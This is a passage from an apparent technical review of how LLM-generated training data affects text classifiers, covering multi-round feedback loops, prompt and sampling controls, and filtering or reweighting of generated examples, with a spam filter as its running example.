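Proskurina and colleagues conclude that unfairness grows before other serious damage appears, and they propose using it as an early warning. The seeded results alone don't support this very well. The gap rose by 2.7 points in the first round, slightly less than the 2.9 points added by the original training on human biographies. It then stayed level until round three and rose sharply only afterward. By round three, the MMLU score had already fallen by 6.6 points, more than a third of its margin over guessing.

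Falling perplexity also doesn't show that the models were otherwise working well. In the seeded runs, perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training data. It can fall because the model has just trained on that text or because generated text is more predictable. It also fell with human text, to 12.01. Perplexity on held-out human biographies would have been a better test.

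The comparison with the control is stronger evidence than the order of events. After four extra rounds, MMLU was about the same with seeded text as with human text, so the generated text probably did not cause most of the decline. Accuracy was higher with seeded text. Only the gap got worse because of the generated text, and it was 7.8 points larger than in the control. With few-shot text, the gap was 7.5 points larger than in the control by round two, when MMLU was still level with the control. MMLU fell well below the control a round later.

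However, the control repeated the same biographies every round, while the other runs got new text each time, so overfitting may explain some of the control's losses. The original collection has about 300,000 biographies, enough to supply new ones for most occupations.

The researchers also tried starting each new model from an earlier checkpoint instead of continuing from the last round, which limited the other damage. With few-shot text, the gap reached 19.66 in round four, while accuracy was 83.36% and MMLU 39.42%. This is probably the best evidence that unfairness can grow while general performance holds up. With seeded text, however, most of the increase came from the first round of training on generated text, when the gap jumped to 17.51. It was 17.92 in the last round.

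All of these results come from single runs, and gender gaps within occupations were very unstable. After one round of seeded text, recall for fashion models was 19 points lower for men than for women when training continued from the last model, but 46 points higher when training restarted. The overall gap was steadier and moved by about two points in the control, so increases of seven points are unlikely to be pure noise. In the seeded runs that continued from the last model, one other bias measure doubled, but another, the share of cases in which the model preferred a stereotyped sentence, ended slightly lower than it began.

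### Other loops on text

Other multi-round studies of text classifiers are hard to find. Most recent experiments that repeatedly train language models on generated text evaluate what the models write, not how well any model classifies.

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the idea that bias appears before other damage. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B continue news articles and trained it on the results, with fewer left-leaning articles in each round. Over three rounds, the share of right-leaning continuations rose from 56% to 71%, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 58.2% to 56.5%. When they trained on real text with the same shift in articles, the share reached 60%, so most of the rise came from the generated text. But an automatic check for incoherent text found a clear drop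 in quality after the first round, so bias was not the only early damage. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* describes a similar experiment with GPT-2, in which political bias kept growing even when the researchers controlled model collapse.

Wang and colleagues also found that the difference in accuracy between easy and hard maths problems shrank over the rounds. As with the few-shot biographies, a smaller difference between groups doesn't necessarily mean the worse-off group is doing better.

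*Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on their own answers to research questions. After three rounds, the larger model's F1 for naming the right diseases had fallen by 13 points, while it rose by one point in a control that kept training on human answers. The average answer also grew from 42 to 60 words. A classifier trained on such text might learn the wrong associations between diseases and labels, but the study didn't train one.

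He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a label loop in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. Their model wrote reports on real chest X-rays, and each new version trained on the same images paired with the previous version's reports. Over four generations, the share of reports that gave the all-clear despite a serious finding rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. A report contains much more information than a label, but errors spread as they did in the spam example, with scans whose findings were missed becoming training examples of normal scans.

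Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile. By the fourth generation, 95% of the images counted as normal, but 95% also counted as showing a collapsed lung. A keyword search could produce this result by counting "no pneumothorax" as a collapsed lung, but this explanation is a guess.

In a separate text-only experiment, He and colleagues trained language models on radiology reports the models had generated. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample they examined. The only classifiers they trained on generated data were for X-ray images, and they trained those for a single round. *Clinical Model Autophagy*, a viewpoint article about feedback loops in medical records, still describes the danger as theoretical.

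Most of the direct evidence on text classifiers over several rounds comes from one experiment with a very small model, which chose between two occupations at a time. A more useful experiment would train an encoder such as BERT on each generation's texts or labels, with several runs per round, and test it against human labels separately for common and rare kinds of text. Most of the compute would go to the generator, since encoders take little to train.

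## Which controls during generation help?

Someone who needs data for a spam filter might start by running the prompt "Write a spam text message" 5,000 times. Many of the messages will be near copies, and some kinds of spam won't appear at all. To improve the data, the user can change how the LLM samples words, put more information into the prompt, or have people correct the output. Most of these controls make the texts more varied, but the added variety often comes with more wrong labels and more text that no real sender would write.

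### Raising the temperature

The easiest control is to raise the sampling temperature while keeping the same prompt. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), text from OLMo, an open model, was less varied than its training data. A temperature of about 1.9 raised the text's entropy, a measure of unpredictability, to match that of the training data. But the output at that temperature fell outside the range of real text more often, and a second language model gave it a lower probability. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) reports that in a test on multiplying integers, coverage first rose and then dropped as temperature increased.

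Raising the temperature doesn't always produce a better classifier. Chung and colleagues found that it helped with GPT-3, but *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) found no significant improvement with simple prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

One result on labels goes in the opposite direction. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), the researchers checked 100 generated examples at each of two temperatures and agreed with 48% of the labels at 0.2 and 59% at 0.8. With samples this small, a gap of that size would appear about one time in eight even if temperature made no difference.

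Chung and colleagues also tried logit suppression, which lowers the probability of the 100 tokens that GPT-3 had used most often so far. It made the texts more varied but harmed label accuracy more than a high temperature did. That makes sense for spam, because the first words it would suppress include "free" and "prize", which make many messages recognisable as spam. Each method alone improved the trained classifiers, but combining them was hardly better than using a high temperature alone.

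### Real examples in the prompt

If a few real spam messages are available, the prompt can include them, as in "Here are three spam messages. Write another." This makes the generated text more like the messages the filter will receive. In the ten-task study by Li, Zhu and colleagues, including real examples cut the average loss from about 19 points to 8.

On six tasks, Li, Bonatti and colleagues compared five prompts: one bare, one with a topic, and three with one, three or five real examples. The examples came from a pool of 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 1,000 texts for each task and prompt, and RoBERTa was the classifier. With generated data alone, the one-example and topic prompts ranked highest on most tasks. When the researchers also trained on the 100 real examples, prompts with three or five examples did best on movie reviews and news headlines, while topic prompts did best on tweet emotions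 and on two tasks that pair a text with a question or claim. Putting more examples in the prompt didn't reliably help, possibly because the same 100 were reused.

Anyone who has real examples for the prompt should probably train on them too. Doing so raised F1, averaged over the five prompts, by 3 to 16 points depending on the task.

The benefit of real examples is the best-replicated gain in this section. Both Li teams found it on most tasks, and Chung and colleagues found that starting with 15 or 18 real examples improved both the labels and the classifiers. However, all three teams used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

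### Topics and attributes

A user without real examples can still vary the prompt. For their topic prompts, Li, Bonatti and colleagues had GPT-4 list 500 topics, such as "lunch break" and "online dating", and drew one for each request. The spam prompt might become "Write a spam text message about a parcel delivery."

Yu and colleagues vary several attributes at once, a method they call AttrPrompt. A prompt might be "Write a spam text message. It should pretend to come from a delivery company, ask for a small fee, have 10 to 20 words and use texting abbreviations." Each prompt uses a new random combination of values. ChatGPT generated candidate attributes and values, and people picked the good ones.

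Specifying attributes in the prompt, as AttrPrompt does, affects which texts are generated more directly than changing the temperature does. With simple prompts for New York Times articles, 68% of the generated articles seemed to be set in North America and 0.7% in Africa. With attributes, the locations were spread fairly evenly. AttrPrompt can ensure that each listed value appears, but it didn't reproduce the real proportions, because real Times articles also concentrate on North America.

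In the earlier imaginary example, real spam was 60% fake prizes, 30% fake delivery notices and 10% false friends, but the LLM never wrote about false friends. If the user names all three types and requests equal numbers, the largest ratio of real to generated share is 60% / 33%, or 1.8. The error rate on real spam is then at most 1.8 times the error rate on generated spam, by the theorem of Odunlami and colleagues. There was no limit when the generated spam included no false friends. The 1.8 limit assumes that the messages within each type are realistic and that the user thought of false friends.

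Yu and colleagues tested AttrPrompt with GPT-3.5 Turbo and BERT on four tasks with many categories. F1 scores, in percent, were:

| Task | Categories | Simple prompt | AttrPrompt | Real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 26 | 76.2 | 82.3 | 81.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 23 | 57.0 | 65.7 | 81.1 |
| Reddit posts | 45 | 53.8 | 63.1 | 83.4 |
| StackExchange questions | 50 | 41.3 | 47.4 | 63.3 |

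AttrPrompt's gain was 6 to 9 points. On news, it beat real text on F1, though its accuracy was 2.5 points lower. On the other three tasks, it closed about a third of the gap with real text. The longer prompts raised the price by 13% to 38%, to about a dollar per thousand texts, not counting the time people spent choosing attributes. *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching* (2025) describes a way to save some of that time by having an LLM extract the attributes from a few real examples.

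Part of the gain came from a check for ambiguous attributes, which added between 1 and 4 points of F1. Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether each subtopic also fitted one of the five most similar categories, and dropped it if so. For example, "trade tariffs" is a poor subtopic for "economy" when international business is also a category.

The same check could make a spam filter worse. Parcel deliveries come up in both spam and ordinary messages, and dropping them from the ordinary ones would teach the filter to treat any message about a parcel as spam. Using the same topics in the prompts for both classes would be safer, because the filter couldn't then identify spam by topic alone.

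### Hints that varied prompts can add

Li, Bonatti and colleagues found a case where more varied data was much worse. In BoolQ, a classifier reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. Words such as "only" or "significant", which can give the answer away, appeared in 230 questions generated with topic prompts and 11 generated with the bare prompt. RoBERTa reached an F1 of 19% when trained on the topic-prompt data and 71% when trained on the bare-prompt data. They then had the LLM rephrase each question as a web search without seeing the answer, and F1 with the topic-prompt data rose to 77%.

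The paper attributes the improvement to removing the hints, but 208 of the suspicious questions remained after rephrasing. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" gives an F1 of about 77% on that class. If the reported score of 77% is that F1, the classifier may have learned nothing. The paper lists the metric as macro-F1, but a score of 19% would then be lower than always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would get.

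### Topic or style?

The gain from attributes has been only partly reproduced with a newer generator. Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, used GPT-4.1-mini to write conversations with a chatbot. The classifiers had to recognise what the user wanted, such as changing a booking. The researchers separated topic attributes, such as the destination of a trip, from style attributes, such as formal questions, slang or a few bare keywords. The table shows the change in F1, in points, compared with prompts that had no attributes:

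| Classifier | Test data | Topic only | Style only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | Company chatbot | −2.8 | +2.6 |
| DistilRoBERTa | Public dataset | −2.6 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Company chatbot | +3.7 | +5.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Public dataset | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Varying the style helped both classifiers, but varying only the topic made the small encoder worse. This suggests that a list of topics isn't enough for a spam filter, and that the prompt should probably also ask for typos, abbreviations and different levels of politeness. These results are consistent with those of Yu and colleagues, whose attributes included style and length and whose tasks were about topics.

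Another of their experiments suggests that generating data for only some classes is risky. They trained a classifier on generated text for two intents and human text for all the others. Average F1 on the two intents was 0.38, compared with 0.84 when all the training data was generated. The classifier probably learned to recognise the two intents by the LLM's style, which real users don't write in. An operator who has thousands of real ordinary messages and generates only the spam would have the same problem. Generating some ordinary messages too, and keeping any real spam, should make style less useful for telling the classes apart.

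### Rewriting retrieved documents

The user can give the LLM a different real document in each prompt instead of inventing attributes. For the spam filter, the prompt might be "Here is a genuine delivery notice. Rewrite it as a spam message." The document supplies names, places and other details that the LLM would rarely produce by itself.

Divekar and Durrett (2024), in *SynthesizRR*, turned this into a method with the same name:

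1. Collect 50 labelled examples per class, or 100 if there are only two classes.
2. Use each example to search a large collection, such as news articles or product descriptions, for up to 50 related documents. Drop those that are nearly identical to the example or barely related.
3. Have the LLM rewrite each document as a text with the example's label. In the few-shot version, the prompt also shows three pairs of a retrieved document and a real example.

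SynthesizRR produced more varied texts than ordinary few-shot prompting. 8,000 product reviews generated by Llama 2 13B mentioned 480 different organisations with few-shot prompts and 2,718 with SynthesizRR, compared with 3,943 in real reviews.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. The classifier was DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with 435 million parameters, and Llama 2 wrote the texts. Accuracy, in percent, was:

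| Task | Labelled examples only | Few-shot prompts | SynthesizRR | Full real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 83.9 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 91.0 |
| Political bias | 82.5 | 74.5 | 78.5 | 93.2 |
| Indian headlines | 67.5 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 82.5 |
| Product categories | 71.7 | 68.6 | 72.4 | 81.5 |
| Humorous questions | 85.0 | 88.4 | 90.2 | 93.1 |
| Review sentiment | 90.9 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 95.3 |
| Average | 80.3 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 89.4 |

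Classifiers trained on SynthesizRR's texts scored an average of 1.3 points higher than those trained on texts from few-shot prompts. They scored only 1.1 points higher than classifiers trained on the labelled examples SynthesizRR started from, and about 2 points lower when Claude Instant was the generator. Divekar and Durrett report a 12-point gain without examples in the prompt, but they acknowledge that this comparison is uneven because SynthesizRR still used the labelled examples for its searches. They didn't report training on the labelled examples and the generated texts together, which is what most users would do.

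Generated text can become more realistic without training a better classifier. On news topics, SynthesizRR raised the MAUVE score, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text, from 57 to 92, but classifier accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

The method also needs a large collection of text related to the task, which may not exist for a small language or an unusual field. Companies' genuine notices would be a suitable source for generating fake delivery messages, but there is no obvious archive to draw on for messages from scammers who pose as friends.

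### Pushing the classes apart

Correlated sampling, or CorrSynth, generates texts for different classes side by side and makes each one avoid words that suit the others. Kowshik, Divekar and Malik (2024), in *CorrSynth*, adjust the probabilities at every token. Suppose the LLM writes a spam message x and an ordinary message z in parallel. It draws the next token of x with a probability proportional to

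P(token | spam prompt, x so far)^γ ÷ P(token | ordinary prompt, z so far)^(γ − δ)

It draws the next token of z in the same way, with the roles reversed. The number γ sets how closely each message follows its own prompt, and γ − δ sets how strongly the messages repel each other, with no repulsion when δ equals γ.

Suppose "free" and "your" each have a 4% chance of coming next in the spam message. In the ordinary message, "your" also has a 4% chance, but "free" has only 0.04%. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.9, "free" becomes 100^0.1 (about 1.6) times as likely as "your" in the spam message. With δ = 0.5, it becomes ten times as likely.

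Dividing by a tiny probability can also make nonsense tokens likely, so Kowshik and colleagues allow only tokens that are at least a thousandth as likely as the most likely one under the message's own prompt. With more than two parallel texts, the formula divides by a term for each of the others and splits the repulsion between them. The other texts can come from different classes, which makes the classes more distinct, or from the same class, which makes that class more varied.

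Sharper labels aren't always good for a spam filter. If every generated spam message avoids sounding ordinary, the filter won't see the false friends whose whole trick is to sound ordinary. Repulsion within the class looks more useful here, and it was also one of the two best versions in the paper. Accuracy with DistilBERT, a small encoder, was:

| Generator and method | News topics | Indian headlines | Humorous questions | Movie reviews | Average |
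|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini, few-shot | 83.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 | 85.1 | 76.8 |
| Phi-3 mini, CorrSynth within classes | 84.8 | 71.0 | 84.7 | 87.1 | 81.9 |
| Mixtral, few-shot | 72.3 | 47.3 | 82.8 | 87.1 | 72.4 |
| Mixtral, CorrSynth within classes | 78.5 | 68.9 | 86.5 | 88.6 | 80.6 |
| Real text | 91.4 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 88.7 |

These averages come from the four scores in each row. The paper gives an average of 67.5 for Mixtral with few-shot prompts, which doesn't match the scores it reports and makes CorrSynth's gain look like 12.6 points instead of about 8.

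Most of CorrSynth's average gain with each generator comes from one task. With Phi-3 mini, accuracy rose by 16 points on humorous questions and by 1 to 2 points on the other tasks. With Mixtral, it rose by 22 points on headlines. On each of these two tasks, the other generator did far better with ordinary few-shot prompts, so CorrSynth may mainly have improved on two unusually bad few-shot datasets.

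The paper doesn't report how well a classifier performs when trained on the labelled examples alone. In Divekar and Durrett's study, training on the same number of examples gave 83.9%, 67.5% and 85.0% on the first three tasks, close to CorrSynth's scores with Phi-3 mini. But that study used a much larger classifier, and DistilBERT would probably score lower with so few examples.

Too much repulsion seems to produce wrong labels. As Kowshik and colleagues strengthened the repulsion, headlines on different topics overlapped more. They suspect that the extra overlapping headlines were useful hard examples at first and mislabelled ones later. CorrSynth also needs the LLM's token probabilities at every step, so it cannot be used with models available only through an API. Divekar is an author of both CorrSynth and SynthesizRR, and independent tests of either method are hard to find.

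### Correcting the labels

If variety produces wrong labels, people can correct them. At a high temperature, the spam prompt might produce "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday". If a person relabels this message as ordinary, it becomes a good example of an ordinary message that resembles spam.

Chung and colleagues simulated correcting the labels of generated texts to measure how much this could help. Using both a high temperature and logit suppression, instead of neither, raised classifier accuracy by 9.4 points when texts kept the labels the model had been asked to write for, and by 17.8 points when the labels were corrected. With corrected labels, it was worth making the texts more varied than with the original labels.

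Classifiers trained on real data made the corrections on seven of the eight tasks, and GPT-3 made them on the eighth, movie reviews. Those classifiers had learned each dataset's conventions, so their corrections passed on information from real training data. A person who knows only the category names might help less.

Checking every text would also be slow, so Chung and colleagues tried correcting only some of them. They used the corrected texts to train a simple classifier for each label and gave each remaining text the label with the highest score:

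score = 0.3 × (1 if the prompt requested this label, otherwise 0) + 0.7 × classifier's confidence

A text gets a different label from the one requested only if the classifier's confidence in the new label is at least 0.43 higher. With 180 corrected texts, about 3% of a typical dataset, the final classifiers began on average to outperform GPT-3 as a few-shot classifier.

Chung and colleagues found that removing generated texts that fit no label or were off topic did not consistently help. One of them judged 360 texts per task and found that such texts made up 21% of the generated tweets about emotions but less than 4% of the texts for every other task. They suspect that the filtering also removed useful examples near the boundary between classes.

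### A workflow with checks

In *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis*, Halterman (2025) combines several controls and checks the data before using it. One project looked for police actions in Indian news reports on the 2002 communal violence in Gujarat. Only 0.45% of the sentences described arrests, so finding enough examples by hand would have been slow.

Halterman wrote two to six headlines for each kind of event and had GPT-2, already an old model, continue them into about 1,600 stories. Halterman then plotted the real and generated texts by similarity of content, found that the generated ones lacked stories about party politics and a disputed temple site, and added prompts for both. This check needs real texts but no labels, so a spam filter's operator could run it on unsorted messages and look for clusters of real messages with no generated counterpart.

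Classifiers trained on 100 to 500 hand-labelled examples plus the generated stories did better than classifiers trained on 1,000 hand-labelled examples alone. Labelling another 500 sentences would have taken an estimated 3.3 to 5 hours.

A second project had no hand-labelled training data, so it used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write populist and non-populist manifesto sentences in 22 languages. This cost about $2, whereas having a commercial LLM label all 1.1 million real sentences would have cost about $5,500. The project tested the resulting classifier only in English, where it reached 87% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 76% on 450 hand-labelled sentences.

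Halterman also proposes choosing the temperature and other sampling settings by training a classifier, for each combination, to tell generated texts from real ones. The best combination is the one that makes this hardest. Among 56 combinations for tweets about the war in Ukraine, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 99% to 67%. The tweets were used to train a model to find the names of weapons, which isn't text classification. With poor settings, it took 300 hand-labelled generated tweets to match 200 real ones, while 200 were enough with the best settings.

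Generated data can still have a serious gap even when a detector does poorly. In the imaginary spam data, 95% of the generated messages were fake prizes and 5% were fake delivery notices. If each message were perfectly realistic, the best possible detector would call every prize message generated and everything else real. It would be right 67.5% of the time, about the same as with Halterman's best settings, even though the generated data was completely missing one type of spam. It is therefore worth using both the plot of content and the detector.

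### When real examples are already plentiful

Any of these controls should also beat the simplest alternative, repeating the real examples. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compared six LLM methods, using Llama 3.1 8B, with a resampling method called EmbSMOTE on seven datasets with 5,000 real training examples each. EmbSMOTE picks a point between the embeddings of two real texts of the same class and adds the real text nearest to that point, so it adds only copies of real texts.

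The LLM methods did significantly worse than EmbSMOTE in 24 of 42 comparisons and significantly better in two, both times by less than a point. On balanced datasets, no method made much difference. On a very imbalanced dataset with 28 emotions, macro-F1 was 18.2% with no added data, 23.2% with texts generated from a bare prompt, 25.7% with the best LLM method and 29.2% with EmbSMOTE. Inserting random punctuation into real texts gave 28.4%.

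The number of unique texts a method produced had almost no correlation with macro-F1. Inoshita concludes that new texts' keeping the structure of their class matters more, which copies do automatically. Replacing Llama with Qwen3 8B in one of the methods didn't change the result, but both are small models, and a much stronger generator might do better.

Resampling fails on the rarest classes, where an operator would most want help. Some emotions had as few as three training examples, and for six of the rarest, F1 was zero in all five runs with EmbSMOTE, the other simple methods and the bare prompt. Two more elaborate LLM methods, which target particular regions of semantic space, occasionally scored between 7% and 33% on one of these six emotions. This happened too rarely to raise their overall macro-F1, but it was more than repetition achieved, which would matter to an operator with only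 three examples of a new type of fraud.

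## Can bad examples be removed after generation?

An operator can generate more messages than a spam filter needs and throw out the bad ones before training. The person, rule or model used to select which messages to keep is called the verifier. Other methods keep every example but give the doubtful ones less weight. Both approaches can reduce the damage from wrong labels, but neither can add kinds of text that the generator never wrote.

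### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a share p of the examples has the wrong label. The verifier keeps correct examples with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. After selection, the wrong share is

pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

If 30% of 1,000 messages are wrong (p = 0.3), and the verifier keeps 90% of the correct ones (a = 0.9) and 40% of the wrong ones (b = 0.4), it keeps 630 of the 700 correct messages and 120 of the 300 wrong ones. This lowers the wrong share from 30% to 16% and discards a quarter of the data.

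Selection multiplies the odds of a wrong label by b/a. A verifier that keeps 45% of the correct examples and 20% of the wrong ones would therefore also leave 16% of labels wrong, but with half as much data. Adding a second verifier with the original a and b would reduce the wrong share to about 8%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's.

The operator can estimate a and b by labeling a random sample by hand before filtering. A sample of 200 messages would contain about 60 wrong labels, enough to estimate b to within about 12 percentage points.

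### When is a verifier good enough?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, prove a theorem about training on real inputs with model-written labels. The trained classifier is perfect if p is below a breakdown point and always wrong if p is above it:

p\* = 1 / (1 + b/a) = a / (a + b)

Rearranging shows that p is below p\* exactly when fewer than half of the selected examples are wrong. In the example above, p\* is 0.9/1.3, or 69%. Without a verifier, a equals b and p\* is 50%, the same limit as for the random label flips discussed earlier.

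The theorem assumes unlimited data, a linear classifier and two equally common classes, each with a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions. It also assumes that the verifier judges each example independently. "Perfect" means matching the best possible classifier. With limited data, accuracy changes gradually instead of jumping from 0% to 100%. In one of the paper's simulations with a weak verifier, the classifier performed best with about 10,000 selected examples, and adding more made it worse.

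The other two experiments were not about text classification. In the first, a transformer (the type of network behind LLMs) learned to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices from 200,000 correct examples. It then generated answers for training new transformers. A new transformer trained on as many as 10 million unverified answers still did worse than the original. Perfect verification nearly doubled accuracy.

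Feng and colleagues also let a share of the wrong answers through. The new transformer overtook the original once p\* reached about 0.65. They call this close to the original's error rate, but their table gives the original an accuracy of 20%, so its error rate was about 80%. The threshold therefore fits this task only loosely, perhaps because an eigenvalue can be wrong in many ways and a spam label in only one.

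In the second experiment, Llama-2 7B wrote news summaries, and the researchers kept only some of them for training. Selecting summaries with Llama-3, which was better at summarising, worked about as well as selecting at random. Selecting the summaries that were most predictable to Llama-2 worked better. A stronger model isn't automatically a better verifier, so it makes sense to measure a and b for each candidate verifier.

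### Mistakes the verifier shares

An average value of b can hide a systematic error. Suppose an LLM labels 1,000 real messages and gets 300 wrong, including all 100 genuine delivery notices, which it marks as spam. A second LLM, acting as the verifier, makes the same mistake about delivery notices but catches 90% of the other 200 errors.

The verifier keeps 120 of the 300 wrong labels (100 + 20), so b is 0.4, as before. If a is still 0.9, the overall wrong share again falls to 16%, well below one half. But all the delivery notices still have the wrong label, and they now make up 13% of the training data instead of 10%, so a classifier trained on this data will learn to block them.

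Choosing a verifier from a different company doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had LLM judges pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

Suppose one LLM assigns spam labels, another checks them, and each is wrong on 8% of messages. The operator keeps only the labels on which both LLMs agree.

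| Errors | Both wrong | Wrong share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Shared 7.7 times as often | 4.9% | 5.3% |

The check would remove nearly all of the wrong labels if errors were independent, but with errors shared this often, it would lower the proportion of wrong labels only from 8% to 5.3%.

The judges' errors may overlap less than Hossain and colleagues measured. If a reference answer is wrong, good judges will all disagree with it and appear to make the same mistake. These judges are accurate enough that if even 2% of the reference answers were wrong, those answers would account for about a quarter of the judges' apparent errors.

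Weaker models' mistakes were more independent but also more frequent. The average error correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Still, a majority vote of six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

An LLM can't reliably measure this problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that LLM judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Estimating b therefore requires some human labels, as Lu and Smith's remedies did.

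A model that repeatedly retrains on its own filtered output can gradually take on the verifier's mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this in linear regression, using a verifier that accepts a data point only if it is close enough to the verifier's own prediction. Filtering can help at first because it reduces random error. Over many rounds, however, the model's predictions converge to the verifier's, whether or not those are correct. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the model converges but not what it converges to.

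Filtering can produce large early gains. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. Its final digits looked much like those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images, while the digits from an unfiltered loop degraded badly. They also criticise the theorem in *Beyond Model Collapse* for treating wrong labels as random noise, when a real generator's mistakes depend on the input.

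### What a filter cannot restore

In the earlier imaginary dataset, the LLM wrote about fake prizes and delivery notices but never about strangers posing as a friend in need. No values of a and b can change that, because there are no such messages to keep. A filter can also widen the gap by removing the few unusual messages the LLM did write.

In *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Schindler and Ruz (2026) tested a filter that keeps the generated texts closest to real examples of the same class. They had 10, 25 or 50 real examples per class and generated three candidates for each text they needed, mostly with Gemini 3 Flash. The filter measured closeness using embeddings of the texts from an encoder. Schindler and Ruz then trained simple classifiers on the embeddings and measured macro-F1 on real test sets.

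Adding the filtered texts to the real examples raised macro-F1 by 1.75 points. In a separate test, keeping the best half of the candidates beat keeping all of them by only 0.52 points, so most of the benefit probably came from the generated text rather than the filter. The paper concludes from this small difference that roughly half of the candidates add harmful noise, but that conclusion seems too strong.

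A version of the method that also weighted the texts beat SMOTE by 4.9 points with ten real examples per class and by 0.8 points with 50. SMOTE creates new points between the embeddings of real texts. On a dataset with 77 classes, the method did a point worse than SMOTE. Difficult classes seemed to gain the most. For example, F1 on angry messages rose from 28% to 45% with ten examples per class.

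Whether filtering helps with rare spam depends on the real examples. If they include spam that pretends to come from a friend, the filter will keep similar generated messages. If they don't, such a message will look more like ordinary mail than spam, and the filter will probably reject it. Stricter filters can reject almost all generated examples. In a related task, finding names in text, Schindler and Ruz's strictest filter accepted no candidates in six of nine setups.

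### Learning weights without human labels

Instead of deciding whether to keep each example, a method can give it a weight that sets how much it affects training. SunGen, introduced by Gao, Pi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning*, learns these weights from generated data alone:

1. Generate a training set and a separate validation set. Give every training example a weight of 0.5.
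2. Train a classifier to minimise the weighted cross-entropy, the average of −wᵢ log f(yᵢ|xᵢ). Here wᵢ is the weight of example i, and f(yᵢ|xᵢ) is the probability the classifier gives to its label.
3. Evaluate the classifier on the generated validation set with a loss that tolerates wrong labels.
4. Calculate how each weight affected that loss, adjust the weights to reduce it, and return to step 2.

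Gao and colleagues repeated this cycle 50 times. It only works because of the loss in step 3, which, apart from a constant factor, is the average of 1 − f(y|x). Suppose there are two classes, a random share p of the validation labels is wrong, and the classifier gives the true label a probability f. The expected loss is

(1 − p)(1 − f) + pf = (1 − p) − (1 − 2p)f

If p is below one half, this loss is lowest when f is 1, so the classifier does best by giving the true label full probability, even though some validation labels are wrong. Cross-entropy would be lowest at f = 1 − p, where the classifier's predictions reproduce the label noise.

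The argument fails for systematic errors. If the generator labels every delivery notice as spam in both sets, a classifier that does the same will score well on the robust loss. SunGen also assumes that some set of weights would turn the generated distribution into the real one. Gao and colleagues consider this reasonable because language models cover a wide range of text, but the assumption doesn't hold if the generated data contains no false friends.

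The generator was GPT2-XL, a 2019 model that made many labelling mistakes. It generated 200,000 texts per task, and the researchers used them to train DistilBERT and a much smaller LSTM, an older type of network. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The separate averages for sentiment and other tasks are calculated from the paper's results.

| Classifier and tasks | Generated, unweighted | SunGen | Human data |
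|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, all eight tasks | 74.4 | 81.6 | 86.9 |
| DistilBERT, all eight tasks | 83.2 | 86.0 | 92.3 |
| DistilBERT, five sentiment tasks | 85.9 | 88.3 | 89.7 |
| DistilBERT, three other tasks | 78.8 | 82.1 | 96.5 |

With DistilBERT, SunGen closed most of the gap to human data on sentiment but left a 14-point gap on the other tasks, which were sorting news and encyclopedia entries by topic and telling subjective sentences from objective ones. This would make sense if the main problem was wrong labels on the sentiment task and missing kinds of text on the others, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

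Mislabelled texts did tend to get low weights. The labels matched an accurate classifier's predictions for only 5% of the 10,000 generated movie reviews with the lowest weights, but for 86% of those with the highest. A simpler filter, which removed examples if a classifier assigned low confidence to their labels, was less reliable. It raised the LSTM's accuracy on the movie reviews from 71.5% to 80.0% but lowered it on Amazon reviews from 80.5% to 70.4%.

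### Weights from a few hundred real examples

Kuo and colleagues, whose comparison of small real and large generated datasets came up earlier, use a little real data to set the weights. They train one BERT model on 200 to 400 real examples and another on the generated ones. The weight of a generated text x with label y is

w = P′(y|x) / Q(y|x)

P′, the quality checker, is the probability of the label under the model trained on real data, and Q, the diversity checker, is its probability under the model trained on generated data. The final classifier then minimises cross-entropy with these weights.

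For example, if the two models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95 to a text's label, the text gets a weight of 0.95. A probably mislabelled text with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.125. A text with 0.8 and 0.5 gets 1.6, because its label fits the real data but isn't obvious from the generated data.

This method is called IMP-Loss. A variant that uses less compute, DIMP-Loss, replaces Q with the current prediction of the classifier being trained, so it doesn't need a separate model of the generated data. Each example's weight then changes as the classifier learns.

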